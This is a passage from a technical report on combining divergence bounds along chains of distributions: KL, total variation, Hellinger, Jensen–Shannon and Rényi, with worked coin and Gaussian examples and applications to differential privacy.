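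TV ≤ √(Tε/2), instead of T√(ε/2).

With T = 100 steps and ε = 10⁻⁴ per step, adding the KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation bound of √0.005 ≈ 0.071, while applying the inequality at every step and adding the results gives about 0.707. The second bound becomes vacuous after 142 steps, the first only after 20,000. Adding the divergences first is often enough to fix a proof whose bound has become vacuous.

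The T√(ε/2) bound is valid but loose. It comes from a chain of hybrids, where H_t takes its first t steps from P and the rest from Q. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one step, so each link has a KL divergence of at most ε. The cross terms in this chain are all zero because the ratio of H_t to H_(t−1) depends only on the first t steps, and P and H_t have the same distribution over those steps. The KL divergences of the links therefore add up exactly to KL(P||Q), and converting each one to TV before summing loses this additivity.

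Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, give a computer-checked proof for encryption that lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The small errors in the decrypted answers can reveal the secret key, so a standard defence adds Gaussian noise to each answer. If the noise is γ times as wide as the largest error and each answer is a single number, the KL divergence between the real answer and a harmless simulated one is at most 1/(2γ²) nats. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each answer and adding the results limits the advantage of an attacker who sees q answers to q/(2γ). Adding the KL divergences first and applying the inequality once limits it to √q/(2γ). To keep the advantage to at most 0.01 for a million answers, the first method requires γ = 50 million and the second requires 50,000, so the first would make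 the answers less precise unnecessarily.

The attacker may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, so the KL bound has to hold after every history that can occur. Lee and colleagues credit the general principle to Micciancio and Walter, who called it "Pythagorean probability preservation".

The same approach appears in learning theory. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) compares training with exact gradients to training with slightly altered ones, with Gaussian noise added at each step in both runs. It sums the KL divergences over T steps and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which gives a TV bound that grows with √T. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same over the tokens of a language model's output, then takes the smaller of this bound and the sum of the per-token TVs.

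Taking the minimum helps because proofs sometimes bound TV directly. Suppose each of 100 steps has a TV of 10⁻⁸ and a KL divergence of 0.01, like the second link of the coins with L = 10⁶. Adding the TVs gives a bound of 10⁻⁶, while adding the KL divergences and then applying Pinsker's inequality gives 0.707.

Adding KL divergences before taking a square root also helps when a proof bounds many averages at once. If R is a joint distribution of n variables and M is a distribution under which they are independent, the KL divergences of the individual variables sum to at most KL(R||M). *Exponential Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomial Sources* (2026) uses this to show that if each variable has a function with values in an interval of length 1, the averages of these n functions under R and M differ by at most √(n·KL(R||M)/2) in total. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the joint distributions and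 using the result for each average would give a total bound √n times larger.

A bound can also be loose because it is rounded up after the conversion, not only because the conversion comes too early. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies Pinsker's inequality to T − 1 links, each with KL divergence at most (K+1)ε/T, in a proof about a controller with planning horizon K. The resulting bounds sum to (T − 1)√((K+1)/T)·√(ε/2), which grows roughly with √T for a fixed K. The last line of the proof rounds this sum up to T√(ε/2), which is about 4.5 times as large when K = 4 and T = 100.

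The rule fails where the chain rule does not apply, as with the ten Gaussian shifts in the table. Adding their KL divergences first would bound the TV by 0.22, but the actual TV is 0.52. Anyone checking a proof that adds KL divergences needs to know whether the links are successive steps of one sequence or successive versions of the same distribution.

### No way back to KL

A small TV does not bound KL, as the coins with L = 10⁶ showed. *On the Independence Assumption in Quasi-Cyclic Code-Based Cryptography* (2025) points out that KL can even be infinite, since an outcome impossible under Q can have an arbitrarily small positive probability under P. Reverse inequalities exist, but they need more information, such as a bound on the density ratio. Without such information, any step of a proof that needs KL, including the chain rule, has to come before the conversion to TV.

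## Chaining in Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon distance, and returning to KL

Hellinger distance H and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS are also metrics, so a proof can chain links in them as it does in TV. This loses less than chaining in TV because the squares of these metrics are on the scale of KL. If a link has KL divergence ε, its H² is at most ε and its JS is at most ε/2, whereas its TV can be about √(ε/2).

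### Two inequalities

Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, proves H² ≤ KL by comparing the two quantities at each outcome. Let u be the ratio Q/P at an outcome. Then H² is the average under P of (√u − 1)², and KL(P||Q) is the average under P of u − 1 − log u, since u averages to 1. (If some outcomes are possible under Q but not under P, both quantities gain the same extra term.) The second function minus the first is 2(√u − 1 − log √u), which is never negative because log y ≤ y − 1.

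The inequality for JS follows from the compensation identity, which gave KL(P||Q) = 2KL(M||Q) + 2JS(P,Q), where M is the midpoint of P and Q. Dropping the first term on the right gives JS(P,Q) ≤ KL(P||Q)/2.

Both inequalities are loose by a factor of two when the density ratio is close to 1 at every outcome, because then KL ≈ 2H² ≈ 4JS. For the fair coin and the coin with heads probability 0.25, KL, 2H² and 4JS are 0.144, 0.136 and 0.135. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, prove that such ratios between divergences hold exactly in the limit as the largest density ratio tends to 1. A small KL divergence alone does not guarantee these approximations, since in the second link of the coins with L = 10⁶, KL is 0.01 and H² is 10⁻⁸.

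The bound H² ≤ KL cannot be tightened by a factor of two in general. If heads has probability 0 under P and 0.01 under Q, KL(P||Q) is 0.01005 and H² is 0.01003. But a proof that bounds both directions of KL can recover the factor, because H² ≤ (KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P))/4, an inequality that Sason and Verdú include in their survey of known results. If both directions are at most ε, then H² ≤ ε/2.

### The chained bound

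Suppose the links of a chain P_0, P_1, …, P_n have KL divergences of at most ε_1, …, ε_n, each in either direction. Each link then has a Hellinger distance of at most √ε_i. Adding these and squaring the sum gives

H²(P_0,P_n) ≤ (Σ√ε_i)² ≤ nΣε_i,

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The same argument gives JS(P_0,P_n) ≤ ½(Σ√ε_i)². The first form is worth keeping when the links are unequal. With one link of 0.01 and nine of 0.0001, it gives 0.036, while nΣε_i is 0.109.

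With n equal links, the bound on H² is n²ε, which grows quadratically, as KL does for Gaussians shifted repeatedly in one direction. The table lists this bound for those Gaussians with ε = 0.01, next to the TV bound from Pinsker's inequality. H² can be at most 2.

| Number of links | TV bound, n√(ε/2) | H² bound, n²ε | H² bound if both directions are known, n²ε/2 | Actual H² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
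| 1 | 0.071 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.442 |
| 20 | 1.414 | 4 | 2 | 1.264 |

The one-directional H² bound becomes vacuous at 15 links, just as the TV bound does. If the proof only needs TV at the end, Hellinger distance is no improvement here. The inequality TV ≤ H√(1 − H²/4) turns H² ≤ 1 into TV ≤ 0.866, which is worse than Pinsker's 0.707. If both directions are known, H² ≤ 0.5 gives TV ≤ 0.661, and the actual TV is 0.520.

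Chaining in Hellinger distance helps when the links are small and the proof needs more than a bound on TV. For ten links with a KL divergence of 0.0001 each, it gives H² ≤ 0.01. Chaining in TV gives TV ≤ 0.071, which implies only H² ≤ 0.141, because the best general bound on H² from TV is H² ≤ 2TV.

A bound on H² also constrains the probabilities of rare events more tightly than a bound on TV does. By the data processing inequality for H², √P(A) and √Q(A) differ by at most H for every event A. For the earlier event with probability one in a billion under Q and KL(P||Q) ≤ 0.005, Pinsker's inequality allowed P(A) to be as large as 0.05, while H² ≤ 0.005 allows only about 0.005. Applying the data processing inequality to KL itself would give about 0.0004, so passing from KL to Hellinger distance still loses some information about rare events, but less than passing to TV.

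If the links are successive steps of one sequence, adding the KL divergences first is still better. For T steps with divergence ε each, this gives H² ≤ Tε, while chaining hybrids gives H² ≤ T²ε.

### Why the triangle inequality holds

Each distribution P can be represented by the vector with entries √P(x), which has length 1 because the probabilities sum to 1. The Hellinger distance H(P,Q) is the Euclidean distance between the vectors for P and Q, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

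The proof for √JS is less obvious. Endres and Schindelin (2003) showed that √JS is a metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Österreicher and Vajda published a result for a wider class of divergences the same year. Fuglede and Topsøe then found that √JS, like H, is a Euclidean distance, though in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Briët and Harremoës (2008) gave a shorter proof of this in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, using exponential functions, which reduces to one formula for JS.

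Write φ(u) = u log u. Then JS(P,Q) is the sum over outcomes of ½φ(p) + ½φ(q) − φ((p+q)/2), where p and q are the probabilities of the outcome. The second derivative of φ is 1/u, which equals the integral of e^(−tu) over all t > 0. Integrating twice shows that φ(u) is a mixture of the functions e^(−tu)/t², up to terms linear in u, and the linear terms cancel in JS. For a single exponential,

½e^(−tp) + ½e^(−tq) − e^(−t(p+q)/2) = ½(e^(−tp/2) − e^(−tq/2))².

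So JS(P,Q) is the sum over outcomes of the integral over t of ½(e^(−tp/2) − e^(−tq/2))²/t². This is a squared Euclidean distance between two functions, one depending only on P and the other only on Q, so the square root of JS satisfies the triangle inequality.

A power of JS higher than the square root would give slower growth along a chain, but no such power is a metric. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* proves this with coins whose heads probabilities are ½ − t, ½ and ½ + t. For small t, the end-to-end JS is about four times that of each link, so the triangle inequality for JS^α requires 4^α ≤ 2, which means α ≤ ½. *Metrics Defined by Bregman Divergences* (Chen, Chen and Rao, 2008) states the same limit for other smooth divergences built in this way. Chaining with only the sizes of the links therefore requires the factor n².

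### Choosing between H and √JS

Hellinger distance is easier to use with independent samples. The sum Σ√(PQ), which equals 1 − H²/2, is a product over independent coordinates. For m samples from each distribution,

1 − H²(P^m,Q^m)/2 = (1 − H²(P,Q)/2)^m.

For 100 tosses of the fair coin and the coin with heads probability 0.25, this gives H² = 1.94. Because TV is at least H²/2, the TV between the two sequences is at least 0.97, so they are easy to tell apart. An upper bound on TV derived from their KL of 14.4 nats could not show this.

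JS has no such product formula, but it is a mutual information. If a fair coin toss chooses between P and Q, and we draw one outcome from the chosen distribution, then JS(P,Q) is the information that the outcome carries about the toss, so it is at most log 2 = 0.693 nats. Briët and Harremoës call √JS the "transmission metric" because JS is also the rate at which a channel with those two output distributions transmits information when both inputs are equally likely. JS is convenient when the rest of the proof uses entropies and mutual informations, as in the theory of natural latents. The imitation-learning bounds discussed later use H.

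In most other cases the choice between Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon distance matters little, because they are within a constant factor of each other. The table lists the main relations in this report's conventions, with their values for the same two coins.

| Relation | Values for the two coins |
| --- | --- |
| H² ≤ KL | 0.068 ≤ 0.144 |
| JS ≤ KL/2 | 0.034 ≤ 0.072 |
| (log 2)/2 · H² ≤ JS ≤ H²/2 | 0.0236 ≤ 0.0338 ≤ 0.0341 |
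| H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H√(1 − H²/4) | 0.034 ≤ 0.250 ≤ 0.259 |
| JS ≤ TV · log 2 | 0.034 ≤ 0.173 |

These constants depend on whether a paper includes a factor of 1/2 in H² and on how it defines JS. Sason and Verdú use the sum of the two KL divergences from the midpoint, which is twice the average used here. A quick test is to evaluate the paper's formulas for H² and JS on two distributions that share no outcomes. H² is then 2 without the factor of 1/2 and 1 with it, and JS is log 2 under the definition used here and 2 log 2 under Sason and Verdú's.

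### Returning to KL when density ratios are bounded

If the proof needs KL(P_0||P_n) after chaining in Hellinger distance, it has to reverse H² ≤ KL. The reverse inequality requires an additional assumption. Suppose P/R ≤ M at every outcome. Then

KL(P||R) ≤ (2 + log M) H²(P,R).

The usual citation for this bound is Yang and Barron (1998), in *An asymptotic property of model selection criteria*. It can be proved by another comparison outcome by outcome:

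1. Let t = P/R. Since t averages to 1 under R, KL(P||R) is the average under R of t log t − t + 1, and H² is the average under R of (√t − 1)². Neither function is ever negative.
2. For t ≤ 1, the first function is at most twice the second. Their difference, 2(√t − 1)² − (t log t − t + 1), is zero at t = 1 and decreases as t rises towards 1, so it is positive before then.
3. For t ≥ 1, the first function is at most 2 + log t times the second. With s = √t, this reduces to log s ≤ (s − 1)(3s − 1)/(4s − 2). The two sides agree at s = 1, and the derivative of the right side minus that of the left is (s − 1)²(3s − 1)/(s(2s − 1)²), which is never negative.
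4. Since t never exceeds M, the factor is at most 2 + log M everywhere, and averaging under R gives the result.

Sason and Verdú give the best possible constant, (M log M + 1 − M)/(√M − 1)². It tends to 2 as M approaches 1, and is 2.5 at M = 4, 4.5 at M = 100 and 12.8 at M = 10⁶. For large M it is close to log M − 1, so the simpler formula is too large by about 3.

If H² is defined with a factor of 1/2, the constant 2 + log M doubles to 4 + 2 log M. Using 2 + log M with this definition gives a false bound when M is near 1, because KL is then about four times H².

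Combining the bound with the chain gives

KL(P_0||P_n) ≤ (2 + log M)(Σ√ε_i)².

Only the ratio P_0/P_n has to be bounded, so ratios involving the intermediate distributions can be unbounded. If a bound M_i on P_(i−1)/P_i is known for each link, the product of the M_i is a valid M, so the smallest valid log M is at most the sum of the log M_i.

For Bullock's coins, with heads probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the largest ratio between the ends is 5, and the best constant is 2.65. The link divergences of 0.144 and 0.092 give H² ≤ 0.467, so KL(P||R) ≤ 1.24, compared with an actual value of 0.511. More than half of this bound comes from using H² ≤ KL on each link. Computing the two Hellinger distances directly gives H² ≤ 0.214 and KL(P||R) ≤ 0.567, so it is worth checking whether the proof can bound the links in Hellinger distance from the start.

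### How the rare-outcome example fails

For the coins with L = 10⁶, chaining in Hellinger distance works. Each link is at most 0.01 nats, so H²(P,R) is at most 0.035. Its actual value is 0.00072.

But the ratio P/R for heads is about e^(999,993), so log M is about a million. Multiplying 2 + log M by the actual H² gives a bound of 724.0 nats, and the actual KL divergence is 723.8, so a better conversion could lower the bound by only about 0.2 nats. Nearly all of the end-to-end divergence comes from multiplying a small H² by a very large log M.

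Even a bound on the average density ratio does not prevent this. Kaji gives an example where P is uniform on [0, 1], and R has density θ on [0, θ] and 1 + θ on the rest. The average of P/R under P is at most 2 for every θ, but KL/H² grows like log(1/θ) as θ shrinks, and is 12.8 at θ = 10⁻⁶.

### Unbounded ratios with light tails

Requiring P/R ≤ M at every outcome is often too strict. It excludes two Gaussians with equal variance and different means, since their density ratio has no upper limit, although KL is only about twice H² when the means are close. What matters is how much the large ratios contribute to KL. Kaji proves that

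KL(P||R) ≤ 3H²(P,R) + the average under P of log(P/R), counting only outcomes where P/R > 4.

Kaji also proves that this tail average is at most 3KL(P||R). So KL is within a constant factor of H² exactly when the tail average is. Any fixed threshold above 1 would work in place of 4, with different constants.

For the two ends of the ten-link Gaussian chain, H² is 0.442 and the tail average is 0.936, which gives KL ≤ 2.26 nats, while the actual divergence is 1 nat. For the coins with L = 10⁶, the tail average is about 724 nats.

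A 1995 theorem by Wong and Shen also allows unbounded ratios. It assumes that for some δ between 0 and 1, the average under P of (P/R)^δ, restricted to outcomes where P/R exceeds e^(1/δ), is at most a constant times H². Kaji shows that this condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. If the ratios have a known bound, using it directly can give a smaller constant. For ratios up to about 100 million, Sason and Verdú obtain a constant of 17.5, which they note is smaller than the one from Wong and Shen's theorem.

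### Returning from total variation

A bounded density ratio also makes it possible to return to KL from TV. Bounds of this kind are called reverse Pinsker inequalities. Suppose P/R lies between m and M at every outcome, and let φ(t) = t log t/(t − 1). Sason and Verdú prove that

KL(P||R) ≤ (φ(M) − φ(m)) TV(P,R).

The proof starts from KL as the average under R of φ(t)(t − 1), with t = P/R as before. Since φ is increasing, it is at most φ(M) where t > 1 and at least φ(m) where t < 1. The positive and negative parts of t − 1 each average to TV in absolute value, which gives the result. If m is unknown, dropping φ(m) leaves a valid but weaker bound.

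For two coins this inequality is exact, because t takes only the values m and M. For Bullock's coins, applying Pinsker's inequality to each link gives TV(P,R) ≤ 0.483, and returning to KL gives a bound of 0.617, about half the 1.24 obtained from the same link divergences through Hellinger distance.

The Hellinger route gives the smaller bound when the links are small enough, because its bound is proportional to ε and the TV route's is proportional to √ε. Suppose a chain has ten equal links, and the ratio between its ends is at most 5. With ε = 0.01, the TV route without m gives 1.42 and the Hellinger route gives 2.65. With ε = 0.0001, the TV route gives 0.142 and the Hellinger route gives 0.026.

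On a finite set of outcomes, a proof can use the smallest probability under R instead of a density ratio. If R gives every outcome a probability of at least r, Sason and Verdú show that KL(P||R) ≤ log(1 + 2TV²/r). For small links this bound is quadratic in TV, which is the right scale, but r is usually tiny when there are many outcomes. With a million outcomes, r is at most 10⁻⁶, so a TV of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 5.3 nats.

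### Smoothing

If no bound on the density ratio is available, the proof may be able to create one by changing the last distribution. Let U be a broad distribution such that P/U ≤ B everywhere, and replace R with the mixture

R_λ = (1 − λ)R + λU.

R_λ gives every outcome at least λ times its probability under U, so P/R_λ is at most B/λ. If there are K outcomes, U can be uniform, and B is then at most K.

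The change to R adds little error. R_λ also gives every outcome at least (1 − λ)R, so KL(R||R_λ) is at most log(1/(1 − λ)), which is about λ. Smoothing therefore amounts to adding one more link to the chain:

KL(P_0||R_λ) ≤ (2 + log(B/λ))(Σ√ε_i + √log(1/(1 − λ)))².

For the coins with L = 10⁶, let U be a fair coin, so B = 2. The table gives the bound and the actual divergence from P to R_λ.

| λ | Bound on KL(P‖R_λ) | Actual KL(P‖R_λ) |
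| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no smoothing) | about 35,000 | 723.8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.73 | 0.0079 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.46 | 0.0013 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.45 | 0.00004 |
| 10⁻² | 0.60 | 0.0029 |

Mixing in a fair coin with weight 10⁻⁸ reduces the divergence from 724 nats to less than 0.01. The bound depends little on λ because λ enters the first factor through its logarithm. A reasonable λ is somewhat smaller than (Σ√ε_i)², so that the extra link does not dominate the sum. The bound is then of order (Σ√ε_i)² log(B/λ), so smoothing replaces an unbounded factor with a logarithmic one.

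Smoothing also does little harm if the original ratios would have caused no problems. For any P, KL(P||R_λ) exceeds KL(P||R) by at most log(1/(1 − λ)), which is about 0.01 nats when λ = 0.01.

However, the result is a bound for R_λ, not for R. This is acceptable if R is a model the learner can modify before using it, but not if the theorem is about a fixed R. A proof that smooths R partway through but states its conclusion for the original R is incomplete, and the discrepancy can be 724 nats, as in the coin example.

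The bound stays finite after smoothing, but the factor in front of H² can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. If each of T symbols can take K values and U is uniform over all sequences, B can be as large as K^T, and log B is then T log K. For 1,000 coin tosses, this is 693 nats.

Sometimes the proof can mix in P_0 itself. By the definition of JS, KL(P_0||(P_0 + P_n)/2) is at most 2JS(P_0,P_n), and therefore at most (Σ√ε_i)², with no assumption on density ratios. Kaji uses the same midpoint, a device due to Birgé and Massart, to analyse maximum likelihood estimation. The learner couldn't output this mixture because it doesn't know the true distribution P_0, but the analysis can still compare each candidate model's midpoint with P_0.

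## Staying in KL by proving more about one link

To return to KL from Hellinger distance or TV, a proof needs a bound on the ratio P/R between the two ends of the chain, and it often has none. It can instead stay in KL throughout and prove something stronger than a KL bound for the link from Q to R. For any distributions P, Q and R and any λ > 0,

KL(P||R) ≤ (1 + 1/λ) KL(P||Q) + D_(1+λ)(Q||R).

The link from P to Q still needs only a KL bound, but the link from Q to R needs a bound on the Rényi divergence of order 1 + λ, which is at least as large as KL(Q||R).

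### Derivation from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

The exact relation KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) + Σ P log(Q/R) contains an average of log(Q/R) under P, whereas a bound on the second link concerns averages under Q. The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects the two. For any function g with finite averages,

Σ P g ≤ KL(P||Q) + log Σ Q e^g.

*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) attributes the formula to Donsker and Varadhan in 1975. The exponential makes the formula useful here. A huge value of g at an outcome that Q almost never produces barely affects Σ Q g but can make Σ Q e^g enormous.

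*On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) has a short proof. Let Q_g be Q reweighted by e^g, so that Q_g = Q e^g / Σ Q e^g. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(P||Q_g) = KL(P||Q) − Σ P g + log Σ Q e^g.

The left side is never negative, which proves the formula, and it is zero when P = Q_g.

The inequality for the chain now takes four steps:

1. Set g = λ log(Q/R). The formula becomes λ Σ P log(Q/R) ≤ KL(P||Q) + log Σ Q (Q/R)^λ.
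2. The last sum is Σ Q^(1+λ) R^(−λ), and its logarithm is λ D_(1+λ)(Q||R) by the definition of Rényi divergence.
3. Dividing by λ gives Σ P log(Q/R) ≤ KL(P||Q)/λ + D_(1+λ)(Q||R).
4. Adding KL(P||Q) to both sides gives the result.

With λ = 1, the bound is 2KL(P||Q) + log(1 + χ²(Q||R)), which *Shifted Composition III* (2024) calls the "KL weak triangle inequality". As λ tends to infinity, the bound tends to KL(P||Q) plus the largest value of log(Q/R). As λ tends to zero, the order of the Rényi divergence tends to 1, but the coefficient of KL(P||Q) tends to infinity.

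### How tight the bound is

No smaller quantity that depends only on Q, R and λ could replace the Rényi term. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) states a known identity between Rényi and KL divergences which, for orders above 1, rearranges to

D_(1+λ)(Q||R) = the supremum over P of KL(P||R) − (1 + 1/λ) KL(P||Q).

For a particular P, the two sides of the bound differ by KL(P||Q*)/λ, where Q* is proportional to Q^(1+λ) R^(−λ). This follows from the proof above, and *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the Donsker–Varadhan formula as an exact identity that includes the corresponding term. The bound is therefore exact when P = Q*, and a good choice of λ brings Q* close to P.

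For Gaussians of equal variance, the best λ makes them coincide. Suppose all three have variance 1, the mean moves by a from P to Q, and it moves by b in the same direction from Q to R. Then KL(P||Q) = a²/2 and D_(1+λ)(Q||R) = (1 + λ)b²/2, so the bound is

½(a² + b² + a²/λ + λb²).

This is smallest at λ = a/b, where it equals (a + b)²/2, the true end-to-end divergence. The same calculation works for Gaussians in several dimensions with a shared covariance matrix, if the shifts, measured relative to that covariance, point in the same direction. It also works for non-Gaussian distributions if KL(P||Q) ≤ ε and D_α(Q||R) ≤ cα for every α > 1, in which case choosing λ = √(ε/c) gives KL(P||R) ≤ (√ε + √c)².

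The best λ also gives the exact answer for coins whose heads probabilities increase or decrease along the chain. Reweighting a coin gives another coin, so some λ makes Q* equal to P. That λ is the change in log-odds from P to Q divided by the change from Q to R. For Bullock's coins both changes are log 3, so λ = 1 gives the exact answer, 2 × 0.144 + log 1.25 = 0.511.

| | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.001, e^(−100) | δ = 0.01, L = 10⁶ |
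| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(Q‖R) | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| D_2(Q‖R) | 0.223 | 86.2 | 999,963 |
| Bound with λ = 1 | 0.511 | 86.2 | 999,963 |
| Best λ | 1 | 0.025 | 0.000011 |
| Bound with the best λ | 0.511 | 0.944 | 723.8 |
| End-to-end divergence | 0.511 | 0.944 | 723.8 |

In the last column, KL(Q||R) is 0.010 nats and D_2(Q||R) is about a million. Anyone who tries to bound D_2 for this link will find that no small bound exists, and so will see the problem before combining the links. Making λ small does not avoid the problem. At the best λ, the Rényi term is only 65 nats, but KL(P||Q) is multiplied by about 89,000, which adds another 659 nats.

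The Rényi term can also be infinite. Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that KL can be finite while D_α is infinite for every α > 1. In that case the inequality gives no information at any λ.

### Rényi divergence at both ends

Sometimes the next step of a proof needs a Rényi bound on the whole chain. Mironov proves one with Hölder's inequality, by which the average of a product is at most E[|X|^s]^(1/s) · E[|Y|^t]^(1/t) whenever s, t > 1 and 1/s + 1/t = 1. Start from

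exp((α − 1) D_α(P||R)) = Σ Q (P/Q)^α (Q/R)^(α−1),

apply Hölder's inequality to the two ratios, take logarithms and divide by α − 1. The result is

D_α(P||R) ≤ ((α − 1/s)/(α − 1)) D_(sα)(P||Q) + D_(t(α−1)+1)(Q||R).

Both links now need a higher-order divergence than the conclusion. With s = t = 2, bounding D_2(P||R) requires D_4 on the first link and D_3 on the second. Other exponents lower the order needed on one link and raise it on the other. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) uses exponents that give D_2(P||R) ≤ (4/3) D_3(P||Q) + D_4(Q||R).

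Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, write the same inequality with a single parameter k > 1:

D_α(P||R) ≤ (kα/(kα − 1)) D_((kα−1)/(k−1))(P||Q) + D_(kα)(Q||R).

Letting α tend to 1 with k = 1 + λ recovers the KL–Rényi inequality. Bun and Steinke use their form for induction along a chain, where it is convenient.

### Group privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Bun and Steinke's version, zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ, requires D_α between the two output distributions to be at most ρα for every α > 1 whenever the inputs differ in one person's data. Group privacy is the corresponding guarantee for k people. Changing their data one person at a time gives a chain of k links.

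Bun and Steinke prove by induction that the guarantee for k people is k²ρ. Suppose it is (k − 1)²ρ for k − 1 people. Let P and Q be the outputs before and after changing the data of k − 1 people, and R the output after changing one more person's data. In the inequality with parameter k, the first term is at most

(kα/(kα − 1)) · (k − 1)²ρ · (kα − 1)/(k − 1) = k(k − 1)ρα.

The second term is at most kρα, and the two sum to k²ρα.

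This is the quadratic growth seen earlier for Gaussians, and adding Gaussian noise attains it. If one person can change the true answer by at most Δ and the noise has variance σ², then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A group of k can change the answer by kΔ, which multiplies the divergence by k². With ρ = 0.001, the KL divergence is at most 0.1 nats for ten people and 10 nats for a hundred. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), Dwork and Rothblum had already proved a nearly tight bound for small groups under a related definition.

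The induction uses only the links on one particular chain. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, uses this to study private counts whose error may grow in proportion to the count n. Larger counts can then have more noise, so the privacy parameter v(n) can shrink as n grows. But an accurate answer must still distinguish two counts that differ by a constant factor, and about n links separate them. This requires n² v(n) to be at least some constant, so v(n) can't shrink faster than 1/n². Fitzsimons also gives an algorithm that achieves this rate.

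It is easy to forget the factor of k². *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) corrects a published theorem on group privacy for an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to a random subsample. The original proof applied a result that required the whole group of r records to change the true answer by at most 1. But the theorem assumed this limit only for each single record, so the group could change the answer by as much as r.

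The original definition of differential privacy, ε-differential privacy, bounds the largest log density ratio by ε in both directions. Largest log ratios obey the triangle inequality, so the bound for k people is kε. This chained bound can still be loose for other quantities, such as TV. Two distributions whose log ratios lie between −kε and kε can have a TV of tanh(kε/2), but *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) proves that no ε-private algorithm reaches that TV for a group of two or more. For four people and ε = 0.5, the largest possible TV is 0.632, while the chained guarantee allows 0.762.

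### Orders along a longer chain

For a chain P_0, …, P_n that has to end in KL, we can apply the KL–Rényi inequality repeatedly, removing the last link each time. Choosing λ = j − 1 when removing link j makes the factors telescope, and the result is

KL(P_0||P_n) ≤ Σ (n/j) D_j(P_(j−1)||P_j),

where j runs from 1 to n and D_1 is KL. Link j therefore needs a Rényi bound of order j. For the ten Gaussian shifts of 0.01 nats each, D_j is 0.01j, every term is 0.1, and the sum is the exact 1 nat.

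D_α(Q||R) can be infinite at high orders α even when KL(Q||R) is small. For example, if Q and R are Gaussians with the same mean and variances 1.1 and 1, KL(Q||R) is only 0.002 nats, but D_α(Q||R) is infinite for α ≥ 11, so this link could be the tenth in this chain but not the eleventh.

Using order 2 throughout is a poor substitute. Each application with λ = 1 doubles the accumulated bound, so if every link has D_2 ≤ ε, the bound after ten links is 1,023ε. With order 11 on every link, each application multiplies the accumulated bound by only 1.1, and ten links with D_11 ≤ ε give 15.9ε. In general, λ should be roughly equal to the number of links, if the proof can bound divergences of that order.

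The orders rise faster when the conclusion is also a Rényi bound and the proof combines links in pairs. Mironov shows that if every link has D_α ≤ ε and α is at least 2^(c+1), the divergence of order α/2^c across a chain of 2^c links is at most 3^c ε. A bound at order 2 after 16 links therefore requires a bound of order 32 on each link, and the result is 81ε. For Gaussian links, this bound is about five times the true divergence. Bun and Steinke's induction avoids this looseness by adjusting the exponents at each step, but it needs a bound on the divergence of every order.

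### Which link to strengthen

The link that ends at R needs the stronger bound. *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability* (2017), a paper on quantum information, proves that D_α(P||R) ≤ D_α(P||Q) + D_∞(Q||R), where D_∞ is the largest log density ratio. It also gives an example in which KL(P||R) exceeds D_∞(P||Q) + KL(Q||R), so the inequality can fail if D_∞ is used for the first link instead of the second. The coins with L = 10⁶ are another example, where D_∞(P||Q) is only 11.2 nats.

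A ratio bound on the first link is not worthless. If P ≤ MQ at every outcome, then

KL(P||R) ≤ KL(P||Q) + M(KL(Q||R) + TV(Q,R)).

To see this, drop the outcomes where log(Q/R) is negative from its average under P. What remains is at most M times the same average under Q, which exceeds KL(Q||R) by at most TV(Q,R), because log x ≤ x − 1. But this multiplies the second link by M, whereas a ratio bound on the second link adds only the logarithm of that bound. For the coins with L = 10⁶, M is about 72,000.

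An intermediate option is to prove somewhat more about each link. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term is at most the square root of the product of χ²(P||Q) and the variance of log(Q/R) under Q. For coins this is an equality. This variance is often easier to bound than a Rényi divergence, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that it is at most a constant times KL(Q||R) when log(Q/R) is bounded above and below.

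If the proof writer can choose the order of the chain, the link with the least-understood tails should come first. A learning guarantee usually controls only a KL divergence from the true distribution, so it belongs between P and Q. A change the algorithm's designer chose, such as adding noise of a known shape, is a better candidate for the link from Q to R because its Rényi divergence may be computable.

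### Obtaining a Rényi or χ² bound

D_α has a closed formula for several common distributions. For two Gaussians with variance σ² and means μ apart, D_α = αμ²/(2σ²). Mironov also gives formulas for Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. If the noise has scale 10 and the centre moves by 1, KL is 0.0048, D_2 is 0.0096 and D_∞ is 0.1.

A two-sided bound on the density ratio also bounds the Rényi divergence of every order. Bun and Steinke prove that if log(Q/R) lies between −ε and ε, then D_α(Q||R) ≤ ½ε²α. In the Laplace example ε is 0.1, so D_2 ≤ 0.01, which is very close to the exact value. Using D_2 ≤ D_∞ instead would give a bound of 0.1.

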